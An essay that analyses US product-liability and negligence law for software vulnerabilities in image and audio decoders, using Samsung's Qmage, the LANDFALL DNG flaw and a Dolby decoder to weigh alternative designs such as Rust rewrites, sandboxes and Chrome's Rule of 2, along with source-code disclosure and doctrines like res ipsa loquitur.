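A test based on users' expectations is harder to apply to people who never use the product. The victim in *Benavides* was a third party, as Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* points out, yet the judge asked what the driver would have expected. If a hospital's file-transfer software leaks patients' records, a court might similarly look to the hospital's expectations. The patients may have a stronger claim in negligence. *U.S. Federal Court Decision Highlights Duty of Care in Software Security* (law.co.il, 2024) describes a ruling that Accellion, which made such software, owed a duty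 to people whose data its customers had stored, partly because those people relied on the product to protect their data.

### Advertising and patches

Advertising can raise what users reasonably expect. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* argued that the name "Autopilot" and Tesla's marketing hid the system's dangers, and the driver had thought the package he bought would avoid crashes. A phone maker that advertises protection against malicious messages would likewise struggle to argue that its customers expected no such protection. A vague slogan about security would help a phone owner's case less, since few people take it to mean that nobody can break in. Advertising is also more useful against phone makers than against suppliers such as Dolby, which are unlikely to have promised phone owners anything about a decoder's security.

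Users know from regular patches that software is imperfect, which helps the vendor's case somewhat. But they have probably also learned to expect the maker to find and fix dangerous flaws before those flaws do much harm, just as drivers who know about recalls still expect their brakes to work. The vendor's argument is much stronger if the owner ignored an available update for months, or kept using a phone after the maker had announced the end of its security support.

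### Where the test is most useful

The test helps most in states that accept consumer expectations as a separate way to prove a defect, when a message takes over an ordinary person's phone without the person doing anything to open it. The owner must still persuade the judge that a malicious picture is more like a slow bump in a car than a serious crash. The European Union's rules are also based on the safety that people are entitled to expect, but without *Soule*'s limits.

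A LANDFALL victim who had to tap a picture from an unknown contact has a slightly weaker claim. Tapping pictures is normal, but many people have heard warnings about files from strangers. A claim is weaker still if the victim opened an unusual file in specialist software, because jurors have no everyday experience with it.

The test will rarely be much help to a company whose server was attacked through a decoder, or to someone whose main complaint is a slow patch. In the case of a slow patch, this is because the test concerns how safe the product was, while negligence deals more directly with what the vendor did after learning of the flaw.

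## Comparing the parser with safer designs

A company that lost data through a decoder on its server can rarely win by pointing to what ordinary users expect, but it can still argue that the vendor should have chosen a safer design. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its avoidable risks outweigh the cost and drawbacks of avoiding them.

In *Barker*, California's highest court said a jury may consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and what disadvantages it would have had for the product and its users. This test resembles the Hand formula, except that the jury judges the product rather than the vendor's conduct. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the vendor has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This helps plaintiffs a lot when the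 product is a closed binary, because the vendor has the source code, the test results and the cost figures.

### The reasonable alternative design

Most states leave the burden with the plaintiff and, in ordinary design cases, require proof of a reasonable alternative design. The usual wording comes from section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third). A plaintiff who relies on it has to show that:

- the product posed foreseeable risks of harm;
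- a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided them;
- the seller, another distributor or "a predecessor in the commercial chain of distribution" could have adopted that design;
- leaving it out "renders the product not reasonably safe".

Because the test also covers designs that a predecessor in the chain of distribution could have adopted, Samsung can't defend itself by saying that it lacked the source code. Samsung had only a compiled copy of Quramsoft's code and could not easily add a check to it, but Quramsoft could have.

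Under the official comments, a plaintiff need not build a prototype and can instead have a qualified expert testify that the alternative was practical. This matters here because nobody outside Dolby could easily build a modified version of Dolby's decoder. Under the comments, courts should also consider the product's overall safety, so an alternative that removes one danger but introduces a worse one does not count.

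Not every state follows section 2(b). Some weigh risks and benefits without requiring an alternative design, and a few rely on consumer expectations alone. Keating (2024), in *Is the Third Restatement of Design Defect a Defective Product?*, notes that any Restatement faces special difficulties because there are fifty states.

### Whether a bug is a design

The legal scholars Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky argued in a 2023 article for Lawfare's *Security by Design* project that vulnerabilities fit this model well. The Biden administration was then considering a federal software liability law. According to the Strauss Center's *Sharma Discusses Cybersecurity Liability Issues* (2023), they prefer product liability to negligence because it would give vendors better incentives, can handle complex legal issues, and would help courts that know less about software than the industry does.

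They mainly argue, in passages that Musser quotes, that product liability makes a manufacturer focus on whether the design is safe rather than on which steps it took. A vendor might follow every recommendation in a security framework and still ship a dangerous decoder. In a negligence case, its records of following the framework would be good evidence of reasonable care. In a product liability case, the plaintiff could reply that the decoder still lacked a check that a feasible version would have had.

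Musser replies that this comparison becomes a review of the developer's process. A carmaker may have to decide whether a stronger frame is worth the extra weight and expense, but a software developer hardly ever has to choose between versions with and without a vulnerability. Removing a known vulnerability usually costs next to nothing, and the expense is in finding it. Sharma and Zipursky accept that a court should judge alternative designs in light of "knowable risks and feasible alternatives". For software, Musser says, this largely means deciding how much testing the developer should have done before release, which is a negligence question.

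Musser is right if the proposed alternative is the same decoder with the missing check added, but his argument is much weaker if the alternative is a sandbox or a safer programming language. Those are design choices with real costs, and a vendor can make them before anyone knows where the bugs are. Musser allows for something like this in a footnote. He gives flaws in Intel chips as an exception to his point about cheap repairs and says product liability would differ most from negligence in such cases.

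An expert can also often see these choices in the binary. Project Zero could tell that Quramsoft's library lacked control-flow integrity without seeing Quramsoft's testing records. A plaintiff who challenges the decoder's architecture therefore depends less on the vendor's internal documents.

Dempsey argues in *Standards for Software Liability* that warranty, negligence, product liability and certification all lead to the same question, "How buggy is too buggy?" He would start with minimum rules about the product, based on a published list of common software weaknesses. Failing to check a length would be an obvious candidate for such a rule. The rule would spare the plaintiff an argument over whether the flaw was acceptable, but it wouldn't settle how much a vendor should spend on preventing flaws it hasn't found.

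### Rewriting the decoder in a memory-safe language

In C, a program usually refers to a buffer by its address alone, so the programmer must track where the buffer ends. Rust normally keeps the length with the address and checks each access against it, unless the compiler can tell that the check is unnecessary. If a file makes a Rust decoder try to write to byte 300 of a 100-byte buffer, the program stops, so the attacker has crashed the decoder but hasn't taken it over. Rust also prevents a program from using memory it has already released, but it does not prevent logic errors, such as accepting a forged signature.

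The best public evidence comes from Android. Vander Stoep (2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that memory errors made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025, the first time the share had been so low. The number of these vulnerabilities had already fallen from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 by 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025).

Vander Stoep also estimates that Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with 0.2 for its Rust code. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw in about 5 million lines, and the Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find flaws in it. Even if the true rate for Rust were a hundred times higher, it would still be one-fiftieth of the rate for C and C++.

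That single flaw was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an image decoder. It occurred in "unsafe" Rust, the roughly 4% of Android's Rust code in which programmers take over some of the responsibility for memory safety. Google caught it before public release, and Android's hardened memory allocator would have turned the overflow into a crash. Rewriting a parser in Rust therefore doesn't guarantee memory safety, and a vendor still has reason to keep its other defences.

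Rust seems to save Google's engineers time. Their Rust changes need about 20% fewer revisions than similar C++ changes and are in review for about 25% less time. Google withdraws medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. This is strong evidence about new code at Google, where many of the same engineers use both languages, but it is little help in estimating what Quramsoft would have to spend to replace a working decoder, especially if it employs no Rust programmers.

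A safer parser need not be slower. Shnatsel (2026), in *Rust PNG crate gets even faster, used by GNOME and Chromium*, reports that Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, has used a Rust decoder for PNG images by default since August 2025. Chromium would accept it only if performance, compatibility and security got no worse. The post appears on the decoder project's own blog, but Chromium's decision to ship the decoder on computers and phones is good evidence that it is fast enough. Chromium has also replaced its parsers for web fonts and JSON, a common text format for data, with Rust ones. However, PNG is a public format with many users, so a vendor can adopt a free decoder that somebody else wrote. Nobody else was likely to write one for Qmage, so Samsung or Quramsoft would have had to pay for it.

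The alternative must also have been available when the product went on sale. The first stable version of Rust came out in May 2015, after Samsung had started shipping Qmage. Java already existed, and Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a guideline for the project's developers, recommends it as a good way to decode difficult formats on Android. It also warns that some of Android's Java functions just pass the work to C++ code. Its example is the standard function for opening pictures, which relies on Skia, the library to which Samsung added Qmage. An app written only in Java could therefore still expose users to the Qmage decoder.

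### Adding bounds checks with the compiler

A vendor can get some of Rust's protection without rewriting the program. Certain compiler options add checks that stop the program before it reads or writes outside a buffer. Some of these options require programmers to mark in the source which variable holds each buffer's length. The checks catch overflows but not other memory errors, such as using memory after releasing it.

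Recompiling a decoder with memory checks and retesting it should cost far less than replacing it. The checks take time, though, because a decoder may access memory millions of times while opening one picture. The slowdown varies from program to program, so a plaintiff's expert would need to measure it on the decoder in question.

Apple's version of the Dolby decoder is an unusually good alternative design because it is the same product with the same features and already runs on phones.

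### Sandboxes and Chrome's Rule of 2

A sandbox limits the damage that faulty code can do, without fixing the code. An app can run its image decoder in a separate process that has no access to the user's files or the network and can call only a few operating system functions. The app sends this process an image file and gets back a plain grid of pixels. If a malicious file takes over the process, the attacker still has to find a way out of the sandbox.

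Chrome's developers use sandboxes as part of what they call the Rule of 2. Their code may do no more than two of the following:

- handle untrustworthy input;
- use an unsafe language, such as C or C++;
- run with high privilege, meaning broad access to the system and the user's data.

Chromium's security team generally won't approve a new feature that processes untrustworthy input, is written in a memory-unsafe language and runs with high privilege. Its guideline cites a Microsoft researcher's finding that memory errors account for about 70% of the vulnerabilities Microsoft fixes each year. In Chromium, as of March 2019, only about 5 of 130 publicly known critical bugs were not obviously memory corruption.

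Samsung's Qmage decoder broke the rule. It was C and C++ code that handled files from strangers and ran inside the Messages app with all of that app's access. A sandbox would have been one solution. The rule also allows risky code if the program can verify cryptographically that the input comes from a trusted company. If Samsung wanted Qmage only for artwork in its own apps, it could have made the decoder reject any file without Samsung's digital signature. That would probably have been cheaper than a sandbox or a rewrite.

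The Dolby decoder on the Pixel 9 already ran in a sandbox, so it complied with the rule. A plaintiff would have to propose a better sandbox as the alternative design, one that adds the missing system-call filter.

Each extra process uses memory and takes time to start, and Chromium's guideline describes this overhead as particularly high on Android. Chromium's developers have also considered giving every website its own process for network traffic. They say this would make an attack on the networking code much less severe, but would "explode" the number of processes the browser needs. They also say the Rule of 2 is preventing them from shipping some features.

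A vendor's lawyer would also point out that Chrome itself doesn't fully follow the rule. Its networking code on Windows is written in C++, handles a lot of untrustworthy data and doesn't run in a sandbox by default. The rule is therefore better evidence of what was feasible than of a minimum standard that everyone meets.

### Generating the parser from a grammar

The LangSec researchers propose using a tool to generate the parser from a formal description of valid inputs. *What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate* (Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2021) considers how this would have worked for ten vulnerabilities and exploits from the summer of 2020. It would have stopped some of them. For instance, hundreds of millions of devices contain networking code from a company called Treck. That code used a length stated in a message to set the size of a buffer, then copied in a name that could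 be much longer. A generated parser would have rejected the malformed message.

In other cases the input was valid. A flaw called SigRed had been in Windows' domain-name software for 17 years. The code stored the length of a record as a 16-bit number, which can't exceed 65,535, but an attacker could use compression to create a valid record that was longer. The length wrapped around to a small number, so the program set aside too little memory. A parser generated from the official format would have accepted the record.

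The Dolby flaw is very similar, and a parser that followed Dolby's public specification would have accepted the file. A plaintiff who proposed such a parser as the safer design would probably lose, because it would have prevented the harm only if the grammar's author had thought to add a limit. The plaintiff would have a better argument with the DNG flaw, because a rule that every instruction must name an existing layer would have excluded the LANDFALL files.

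There is little evidence on how much the method slows programs or how much work it takes to adopt. Ali and colleagues expect the slowdown to be minimal in large programs, but they did not measure it. As far as they knew, few developers had adopted the method, and nobody had studied how easy the tools were to use.

EverParse, a tool from Microsoft Research, also produces a computer-checkable mathematical proof that the generated C code never reads outside its input and accepts exactly the messages that the description allows. Microsoft uses EverParse to check network messages in Hyper-V, its software for running virtual machines, so formal verification is practical in at least some commercial products. But those messages consist largely of fields and lengths. A picture decoder also has to decompress the data, and a proof about the file's layout wouldn't cover that step.

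### Removing a rarely used format

A vendor can avoid every flaw in a decoder by leaving it out. This costs almost nothing and makes the product smaller, but users can no longer use the format. Courts may object that a product without the feature is a different product rather than a safer design of the same one. That objection would be reasonable for a phone that could not open photographs.

Chrome went without JPEG XL, a newer picture format, for about three years. In *JPEG XL Decoding Support using jxl-rs*, a design document for restoring it, Januschka (2025) says the format compresses pictures 30–50% better than JPEG, so its absence was a loss to users. He chose a decoder in Rust because it would expose less to attackers than one in C++. The technology site Neowin reports that this decoder met long-standing security requirements that had hindered the format's adoption. Even then, users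 at first had to turn on an experimental setting to get it.

Removing Qmage would have been much easier to justify, because few owners would have noticed if Samsung had used PNG for its icons instead. A vendor can also keep a format but restrict where it works, as Project Zero suggested for Dolby audio in automatically transcribed messages.

The alternatives differ in how well they would have worked against the three groups of flaws:

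| Alternative | Qmage | DNG flaw used by LANDFALL | Dolby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe rewrite | Would turn invalid writes into crashes; Rust was not yet stable in 2014 | Would stop the decoder when a file named a missing layer | The length might still wrap, but the decoder could not write past its buffer |
| Compiler bounds checks | Likely to stop many of the invalid writes | Likely to help if the checks covered the layers | Already protect Apple's version |
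| Sandbox | Attacker would need a second flaw to reach the user's messages | Attacker would probably need a second flaw | Already present on the Pixel 9; a filter would have added at least a month's work for an attacker |
| Generated parser | Would catch inconsistent dimensions if the grammar covered them | Would reject a missing layer if the grammar covered it | Probably no help, because the file was valid |
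| Removing or restricting the format | Would prevent the attack with little loss to users | Hard to remove; Samsung could limit background scanning | Would block the message route and keep film playback |

### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows which facts the two sides would dispute. A vendor's decoder is on 10 million phones and has no sandbox. Over five years, the vendor can expect ten targeted attacks costing $100,000 each, or $1.0 million in total. There is also a 2.5% chance of a mass attack costing $500 million, which adds an expected loss of $12.5 million.

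A sandbox would cost $0.5 million and prevent 80% of the loss. A memory-safe rewrite would cost $3 million and prevent 95% of the remaining loss.

| | Both risks | Targeted attacks alone |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss with neither precaution | $13.5m | $1.0m |
| Loss the sandbox avoids | $10.8m | $0.8m |
| Loss remaining | $2.7m | $0.2m |
| Further loss the rewrite avoids | $2.565m | $0.19m |

With both risks counted, the sandbox costs $0.5 million and saves $10.8 million, so the plaintiff has a very good case against a vendor that left it out. A vendor that already had the sandbox could reasonably decline to rewrite the decoder, because the rewrite would cost $3 million and save only another $2.565 million.

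If a vendor has neither precaution, the rewrite alone would save 95% of $13.5 million, or about $12.8 million, which is far more than it costs. The plaintiff could therefore propose either design. The vendor could answer that a sandbox would have been better value, but it would then be admitting that it left out a cheap and effective precaution.

The vendor would prefer to leave the mass attack out of the calculation, perhaps because this decoder has never suffered one. If only targeted attacks count, the sandbox is still worth its $0.5 million cost because it saves $0.8 million. The rewrite would save at most $0.95 million, even with no sandbox in place, which is less than it costs. Whether the plaintiff can rely on the rewrite therefore depends almost entirely on the risk of a mass attack, a rare event whose risk nobody can estimate well.

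Small changes in the assumptions also reverse the result for a vendor that already has the sandbox:

- If the sandbox prevents 76% of the loss and not 80%, the rewrite saves a further $3.08 million and becomes worthwhile.
- If the chance of a mass attack is 3% and not 2.5%, the rewrite saves a further $3.04 million, again slightly more than it costs.
- If the vendor is writing a new decoder anyway, it should count only the extra cost of using Rust in place of C++. Google's experience suggests that this could be very low, so Rust would be the better choice even with a sandbox.

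No expert could honestly distinguish a 2.5% chance of a mass attack from a 3% chance, so a court should be wary of any case that depends on such a difference. The case for the sandbox is much more robust, because the sandbox would still be worth $0.5 million if it prevented only 5% of the combined loss.

The sandbox's weak point is its effect on users. If it slowed each phone enough to make it worth $1 less to its owner, that would add $10 million to the cost, and the sandbox would be barely worthwhile. At $1.10 a phone, it would no longer be worthwhile. A vendor defending its design would therefore do better to present measurements of speed and battery life than evidence of its engineers' salaries.

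### The danger of hindsight

After an attack, the safer design looks almost free because the flaw has already been found. Samsung repaired the DNG decoder by adding checks that a layer existed, and a plaintiff could show jurors the new lines and suggest that there was no good reason to omit them. But before the attack, nobody had told Samsung which lines to add, so the relevant cost includes the search for the flaw. If a hypothetical decoder handles memory in 2,000 places and an expert paid $200 an hour needs an hour to examine each one, the search costs $400,000, and the expert might still miss the flaw.

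How serious this problem is depends on the legal test. In *Phillips v. Kimwood Machine Co.* (1974), Oregon's highest court treated a product as defective if a reasonable seller who knew of its danger would not have sold it. Applied literally to software, this test would make almost every exploitable bug a defect, because a seller who knew about a missing check would have added it. Section 2(b) is fairer to vendors because it covers only foreseeable risks, but it does not require the vendor to have foreseen the exact bug. By 2014 any competent engineer knew that image decoders written in C tend to contain memory errors.

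Jurors may also overestimate how likely the attack was. If the mass attack in the example happens, the jury will hear about $500 million of damage, and the vendor will have difficulty persuading them that it was right to treat the attack as a 2.5% risk. The vendor's estimates from before the attack would help if they were honest and recent.

In federal courts, a plaintiff generally can't use a repair made after the injury to prove that the original design was defective. They can use it to prove that a safer design was feasible, but only if the vendor disputes this. California's courts allow such repairs as evidence of a defect in strict liability cases. Someone infected with LANDFALL in February 2025 might therefore be able to use Samsung's April patch to prove a defect in a strict liability case in a California state court, but generally not in a federal court.

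A plaintiff can avoid much of the hindsight problem by choosing an alternative design that the vendor could have adopted without knowing about the particular flaw, and by showing that someone was already using it. Chrome, for example, has processed web pages and their images in a sandbox since 2008, six years before Qmage reached Samsung's phones. Samsung could still argue that extra processes were too demanding for phones in 2014, and the plaintiff would need measurements from phones of that age to rebut this.

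Hindsight can also make the alternative look safer than it would have been. Attackers have spent years on the vendor's decoder, but nobody has attacked a Rust version that exists only in an expert's report. CrabbyAVIF had a buffer overflow even though it was written in Rust. A rewritten decoder might also fail to open some genuine pictures. The expert should include a realistic number of such failures in the comparison.

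## Whether withholding the source code adds to the fault

Unlike adding a sandbox or a bounds check, publishing a decoder's source code doesn't change what happens when a malicious file reaches the decoder. If two phone makers shipped the same decoder with a missing check, and only one published the source code, the same picture could take over either phone. Withholding the code can add to a vendor's fault only by affecting what people do. It may prevent a phone maker from finding or removing dangerous code, leave users without a warning, or hide evidence that a victim needs in court.

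### Kamp's proposal and Geer's endorsement

The programmer Poul-Henning Kamp, one of the main developers of the FreeBSD operating system, proposed in 2011 that liability should depend on whether the vendor shares its source code. His law would have three clauses, numbered from zero:

- **Clause 0:** The criminal law deals with damage that someone causes on purpose.
- **Clause 1:** A vendor owes no more than a refund if it delivers "complete and buildable source code" and a licence that lets the customer disable any part of the program.
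- **Clause 2:** Any other vendor is liable for whatever damage its software causes in normal use.

*An Interesting Software Liability Proposal* (Schneier, 2011) reprinted clauses 1 and 2 with Kamp's explanations. "Buildable" means that the customer can compile the code into a working program. The customer must be free to switch parts off, but the vendor need not let them change how the program works. Receiving the code is enough to limit the vendor's liability, even if the customer never reads it.

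Kamp wrote that clause 2 would treat software like cars, blenders and hot coffee. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann objected in a comment on Schneier's post that makers of those products typically pay only when the product is defective. Read literally, clause 2 would make a vendor of closed software pay even if nobody could have designed the program better.

The security analyst Dan Geer (2014) took up the idea in *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, his keynote speech at the Black Hat security conference, and called it a "strawman proposal" by Kamp and himself. He also said that religion and software were the only products that escaped product liability. That was an exaggeration, since the patient burned because of a heart monitor's software had won her case five years earlier.

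*Free (as in Freedom) Software Helps Tackle the Software Liability Issue* (Schestowitz, 2024) reprints Geer's written text, which gives an example of normal use. A salesperson gives a customer a USB stick of product documents, and the customer copies the files. If the computer then joins a network of hijacked machines or sends the customer's card number to a stranger, its operating system is defective. Opening a picture from a stranger is much the same, so Samsung would probably have to pay a LANDFALL victim under clause 2.

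Vendors would have at most five years to improve their software or publish it. To get the protection of clause 1, they would also have to list the components they used and where each came from. Geer preferred to let users protect themselves. His main complaint was that users of closed software can't tell whether they need to and have no remedy if they don't.

Geer told Clausing and Bhargava in December 2016 that he had seen wider recognition of the problem but no concrete law (*Dan Geer Revisits 2014 BlackHat Recommendations*, 2016). Kamp (2022) still called for both product liability and professional liability for IT engineers.

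The engineer Jack Ganssle thought clause 1 naive because most users can't understand source code, and those who do understand it don't have the time or tools to check the millions of lines around them. In *Software Liability Laws*, he compared supplying source code to giving a patient a mass spectrometer and the formula for his blood pressure pills. The patient still couldn't test the pills for purity, and the drug company would still be liable for a bad batch. Ganssle also imagined a hybrid car, sold with a disc containing its source code, whose brakes fail because of a software error, killing five people. He asked whether the maker would owe only the price of the car.

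Ganssle also thought clause 0 was unclear, because a company that uses a sloppy development process has chosen it, so the resulting bugs could be called intentional. Ganssle agreed with the sentiment of clause 2 but doubted that software needed its own law when product liability already existed.

His brake example is a strong objection to the refund limit. The person hurt by a bad parser usually isn't the person who could have read or disabled it. Clause 1 makes more sense between companies. If Dolby gave Google its source code and permission to disable parts of it, it would be reasonable to expect Google to do some checking of its own. Even then, Dolby's licence would only have to let Google switch parts of the decoder off, not add the missing protection. Switching off the flawed code was a good option for Heartbleed, because most websites could manage without heartbeats, but it would be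 a poor option for a flaw in the code that opens every photograph.

### What a phone maker can do with only a binary

Withholding source code makes a supplier's code harder to check. Jurczyk thought the Qmage decoder far too large and complex to review by hand, especially without the source code. It took him many weeks to work out the format's history and purpose. He began to understand parts of the decoder only after he found detailed debugging information in Samsung software from 2010 to 2013. Samsung had also published the source code that connected Qmage to an older version of Skia, but that code called Quramsoft's closed functions to do the parsing.

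Fuzzing is a practical alternative to reading the code. Groß (2020), also of Project Zero, wrote a tool for fuzzing closed binaries and used it on the code that opens pictures on Apple devices. He found flaws and reported some to Apple and others to the maintainers of open-source image libraries.

Samsung was in a better position than either researcher. Quramsoft says the two companies began working together around June 2005, so Samsung had nine years to ask for the source code, an outside audit or test results before Qmage entered Skia. It is not publicly known whether Samsung did. A phone maker that accepted a binary without any of these would struggle to use the lack of source code as an excuse, because it agreed to those terms.

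Keeping the source code secret also gives the supplier more reason to be careful. If only Quramsoft can read its code, other people are less likely to catch its mistakes before an attacker does. In the Hand formula, this raises P, the probability of harm, and so justifies spending more on testing. Secrecy also justifies a faster response to bug reports, because customers can't easily repair the code themselves.

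The argument is weaker when the complaint is that nobody removed the decoder, because Google could have stopped using Dolby's decoder on incoming messages without seeing its source code.

### Whether users needed the source code or a warning

A missing warning can be a defect, and Matt B, a commenter on Schneier's blog, thought most software claims would be of this kind. He argued that vendors shouldn't have to release their code if they explain the danger and how to avoid it in terms that users understand.

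This is a better way to inform phone owners, who would learn nothing useful from a decoder's source code. But a vendor can't describe a flaw it hasn't found. It can only disclose what it knows, such as that it designed the decoder for trusted files or has never fuzzed it. A phone maker could act on that information by not running the decoder on messages from strangers. The phone's owner probably couldn't act on it unless the maker had provided a way to turn the decoder off.

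Dolby could have given a proper warning in a sentence or two without revealing its source code, but its advisory understated the risk. Project Zero thought Dolby should have told the companies using its decoder that an attacker could run code inside it, and let them judge the risk to their own products. A television that plays films from a few trusted streaming services is in less danger than a phone that decodes messages from anyone.

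The list of components Geer proposed would also help without exposing any secrets. Jurczyk found it hard for an outsider to track which Samsung phones contained which Quramsoft libraries. With a list, a bank's security staff could have looked up the bug reports of 2015 and 2020 and decided whether to let employees use the phones. But most individual owners would have ignored the list, and a plaintiff who would have ignored a warning usually can't show that its absence caused the harm.

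### Getting the source code through discovery

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other before trial, a process called discovery. A company normally can't refuse to hand over source code just because it's a trade secret, but the judge can restrict who sees the code and how.

The lawsuits over Toyota cars that suddenly accelerated show how much work it can take to examine a company's source code. Toyota agreed in 2011 to let the plaintiffs' experts examine its code. The Los Angeles Times' *Toyota agrees to reveal computer code in sudden-acceleration cases* (2011) reports that one of the lawyers planned to hire up to 12 experts and said the review could take a year and cost $1.5 million. Manufacturing.net's *Toyota* describes a plan for guards to check tagged sheets of paper so that nobody could walk out with a page of code.

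The two sides also argued over how much code the experts could see. According to IEEE Spectrum, the lawyers wanted about 8 million lines, while NASA had examined 280,000 when it studied the throttle system for the US government. Koopman (2014), an engineer who testified against Toyota, notes that NASA had a tight deadline and limited information. NASA found no "smoking gun", but it didn't rule out an electronic fault.

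In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million against Toyota and found that it had acted with "reckless disregard". Safety Research & Strategies (2013) reports that two software experts who had reviewed the source code and Toyota's development process both called the system defective. Toyota settled within hours, before the jury could decide on punitive damages. The verdict is good evidence that access to source code can change the result of a case, though it doesn't prove that the experts were right about the cause of the crash.

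Access to source code can also come too late for an expert's findings to be used. OC Weekly reports that in the separate federal cases, Judge James Selna excluded an expert's evidence about a particular software bug because it arrived four months after the deadline. He still thought one plaintiff had enough evidence for a trial, according to Claims Journal's *Toyota Loses Bid to Get Acceleration Suit Thrown Out* (2013).

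Hundreds of people were suing Toyota, so their lawyers could justify a $1.5 million review, which a single spyware victim usually couldn't. But a decoder is much smaller than the software in a car, and a researcher may already have found the flaw. Jurczyk put his fuzzing software online, so an expert could rerun his tests on an old Samsung decoder without Quramsoft's help.

The plaintiff would need discovery even if the vendor had published all its code. Source code doesn't show the facts that matter most in a negligence claim: which tests the vendor ran, what its managers knew about the risk, and when Quramsoft first heard about the flaws in its decoders.

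A plaintiff generally has to state a plausible claim before the defendant must hand over anything in discovery. If no researcher has yet described the flaw, a closed binary hurts the victim's case most at this stage.

### Res ipsa loquitur

A plaintiff can sometimes win a negligence case without showing exactly what the defendant did wrong, under a rule called *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"). The rule comes from *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), in which a barrel of flour fell from a merchant's window and hit a man in the street. The English court let the jury infer that the merchant had been careless.

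Coleman (1999), in *Myrlak v. Port Auth. of NY and NJ*, sets out New Jersey's conditions:

- The accident is of a kind that ordinarily suggests negligence.
- The thing that caused it was under the defendant's exclusive control.
- Nothing suggests that the plaintiff caused it.

A plaintiff may be able to use the rule even after the thing has left the defendant's control, by showing that nobody has mishandled or altered it since. The defendant then has to explain what happened, because it knows more than the plaintiff, but the plaintiff must still persuade the jury.

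The reason for this rule applies very well to closed code, because the vendor knows far more about its decoder than the victim does. Secrecy also helps the plaintiff show that the vendor controlled the code, because a phone's owner can't readily alter a closed binary. If the attack was zero-click, the owner did nothing to cause it.

The requirement that the accident suggest negligence is harder to meet, because careful programmers ship vulnerabilities fairly often, whereas barrels rarely fall out of windows when people are careful. The thousands of files that crashed Qmage are evidence of carelessness, though a plaintiff with that evidence hardly needs a special rule. The Dolby flaw is much weaker evidence, because fuzzing would probably have missed it.

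### The malfunction rule

Product liability has a similar rule in section 3 of the Restatement (Third). A jury may infer a defect, without proof of a specific one, if the incident was "of a kind that ordinarily occurs as a result of product defect" and was not solely the result of something else.

In *Myrlak*, the back of an office chair gave way after five weeks of use and injured a railway employee. The employee's expert could work the levers but couldn't take the chair apart, and found no specific defect. New Jersey's highest court held that *res ipsa loquitur* generally should not be used in strict liability cases and adopted section 3 instead.

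A federal appeals court took a narrower view of section 3 in August 2026. Millentine Coates said the airbags in her 2002 Ford Explorer had gone off for no reason and made her crash. The module that controlled them had recorded nothing. Her expert suggested opening the module and testing a sensor he couldn't find, but nobody did either. Porter (2026), in *Millentine Coates v. Ford Motor Company*, held that she couldn't use section 3 because the car was still available to inspect.

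Coates argued that the module's failure to record anything hurt her case as much as destruction of the evidence would have. The court replied that she was still "theoretically capable" of proving a specific defect. It was predicting US Virgin Islands law and acknowledged that courts elsewhere disagree on the point.

This reasoning would be a serious obstacle for someone attacked through a closed decoder. A crash can destroy a car, but every copy of a decoder is the same, and an expert can usually find another copy. Jurczyk traced Qmage through years of archived Samsung software. An expert with a decompiler could, at least in theory, find the flaw, and AI tools are making that easier.

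The plaintiff could reply that the source code is like the inside of Myrlak's chair, because a product that nobody can open isn't really available for inspection. This reply would be stronger if the vendor's licence prohibited decompiling, since the vendor could hardly blame the plaintiff for not carrying out an inspection it had forbidden. But a court that followed *Coates* would probably expect the plaintiff to ask for the source code in discovery first.

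Spyware may delete the picture that carried the attack, leaving the victim unable to show which flaw the attacker used. Section 3 doesn't solve this problem. *Coates* notes that the plaintiff must still prove the other parts of the claim, including that the defect was a sufficiently direct cause of the injury.

A vendor could also reply that everyone knows software has bugs. Faegre Drinker's *A Bridge Too Far* (2021) describes a court refusing to apply the malfunction rule where the failure was a known risk of the product. The vendor could add that the rule varies by state. In *Ford Motor Company v. Jack Ridgway and Linda Ridgway*, Hecht wrote in a separate opinion that section 3 doesn't accurately describe Texas law.

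The rule suits software better than cars in one respect. Coates would have lost anyway because her Explorer was 14 years old and had been through several accidents and repairs, so the fault might have developed after Ford sold the car. Code doesn't wear out, so if no update has changed the decoder, any flaw in it was there from the start.

### Whether open code is safer

A vendor can argue that publishing the source code wouldn't have protected anyone. Its best example is Heartbleed, where a missing check went unnoticed for about two years even though anyone could read OpenSSL's code.

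Studies comparing open and closed software don't settle the matter. *Fuzz Revisited* (1995) reports tests in which Barton Miller and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin fed random input to basic Unix programs. Between 15% and 43% of the programs failed on the commercial systems, compared with 9% on Linux, whose source code was public. The difference is large, and the test is relevant to parsers because it measured how programs handle bad input. But these were small programs from the 1990s, many crashes don't affect security, and the Linux programmers may have done better for reasons unrelated to publishing their code.

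Guido Schryen's *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (2011) compared published vulnerabilities and patches for 17 widely used open and closed packages. He found that how well a vendor patched its software depended more on its own policy than on whether the code was open. Published vulnerabilities are an imperfect measure because people find more flaws in the programs they examine most, and because a vendor can repair closed code without telling anyone, as Samsung did for months with the DNG flaw.

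Vendors also point out that hardly any customers read source code, and another commenter on Schneier's post thought source code was worthless to 99% of customers. Customers who don't read it can still benefit, because one competent reader can warn everybody else. That only works if somebody actually reads the code, as the Nginx bug shows.

Secrecy has some value to weigh against these uncertain benefits. Toyota described its source code as its "crown jewel", and a company that sells compression technology may have equally good reasons to hide its methods from competitors. Secrecy can also slow attackers, who have to do the same tedious work as Jurczyk. Geer himself expected "nasty surprises" in the short term as badly written code became public.

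Withholding the source code protects least against the attackers who do the most harm. A spyware company can pay an expert for several weeks of work. Jurczyk was also drawn to Qmage partly because it was obscure, which he considered a very strong sign of an attractive target.

### Whether disclosure would have prevented the harm

Even if secrecy was unreasonable, the plaintiff has to show that it made a difference. With the source code for Qmage, Samsung would not have had to test a binary, but one researcher managed to do so without the source. If Samsung never fuzzed the decoder, that failure was a more direct cause of the danger than the secrecy.

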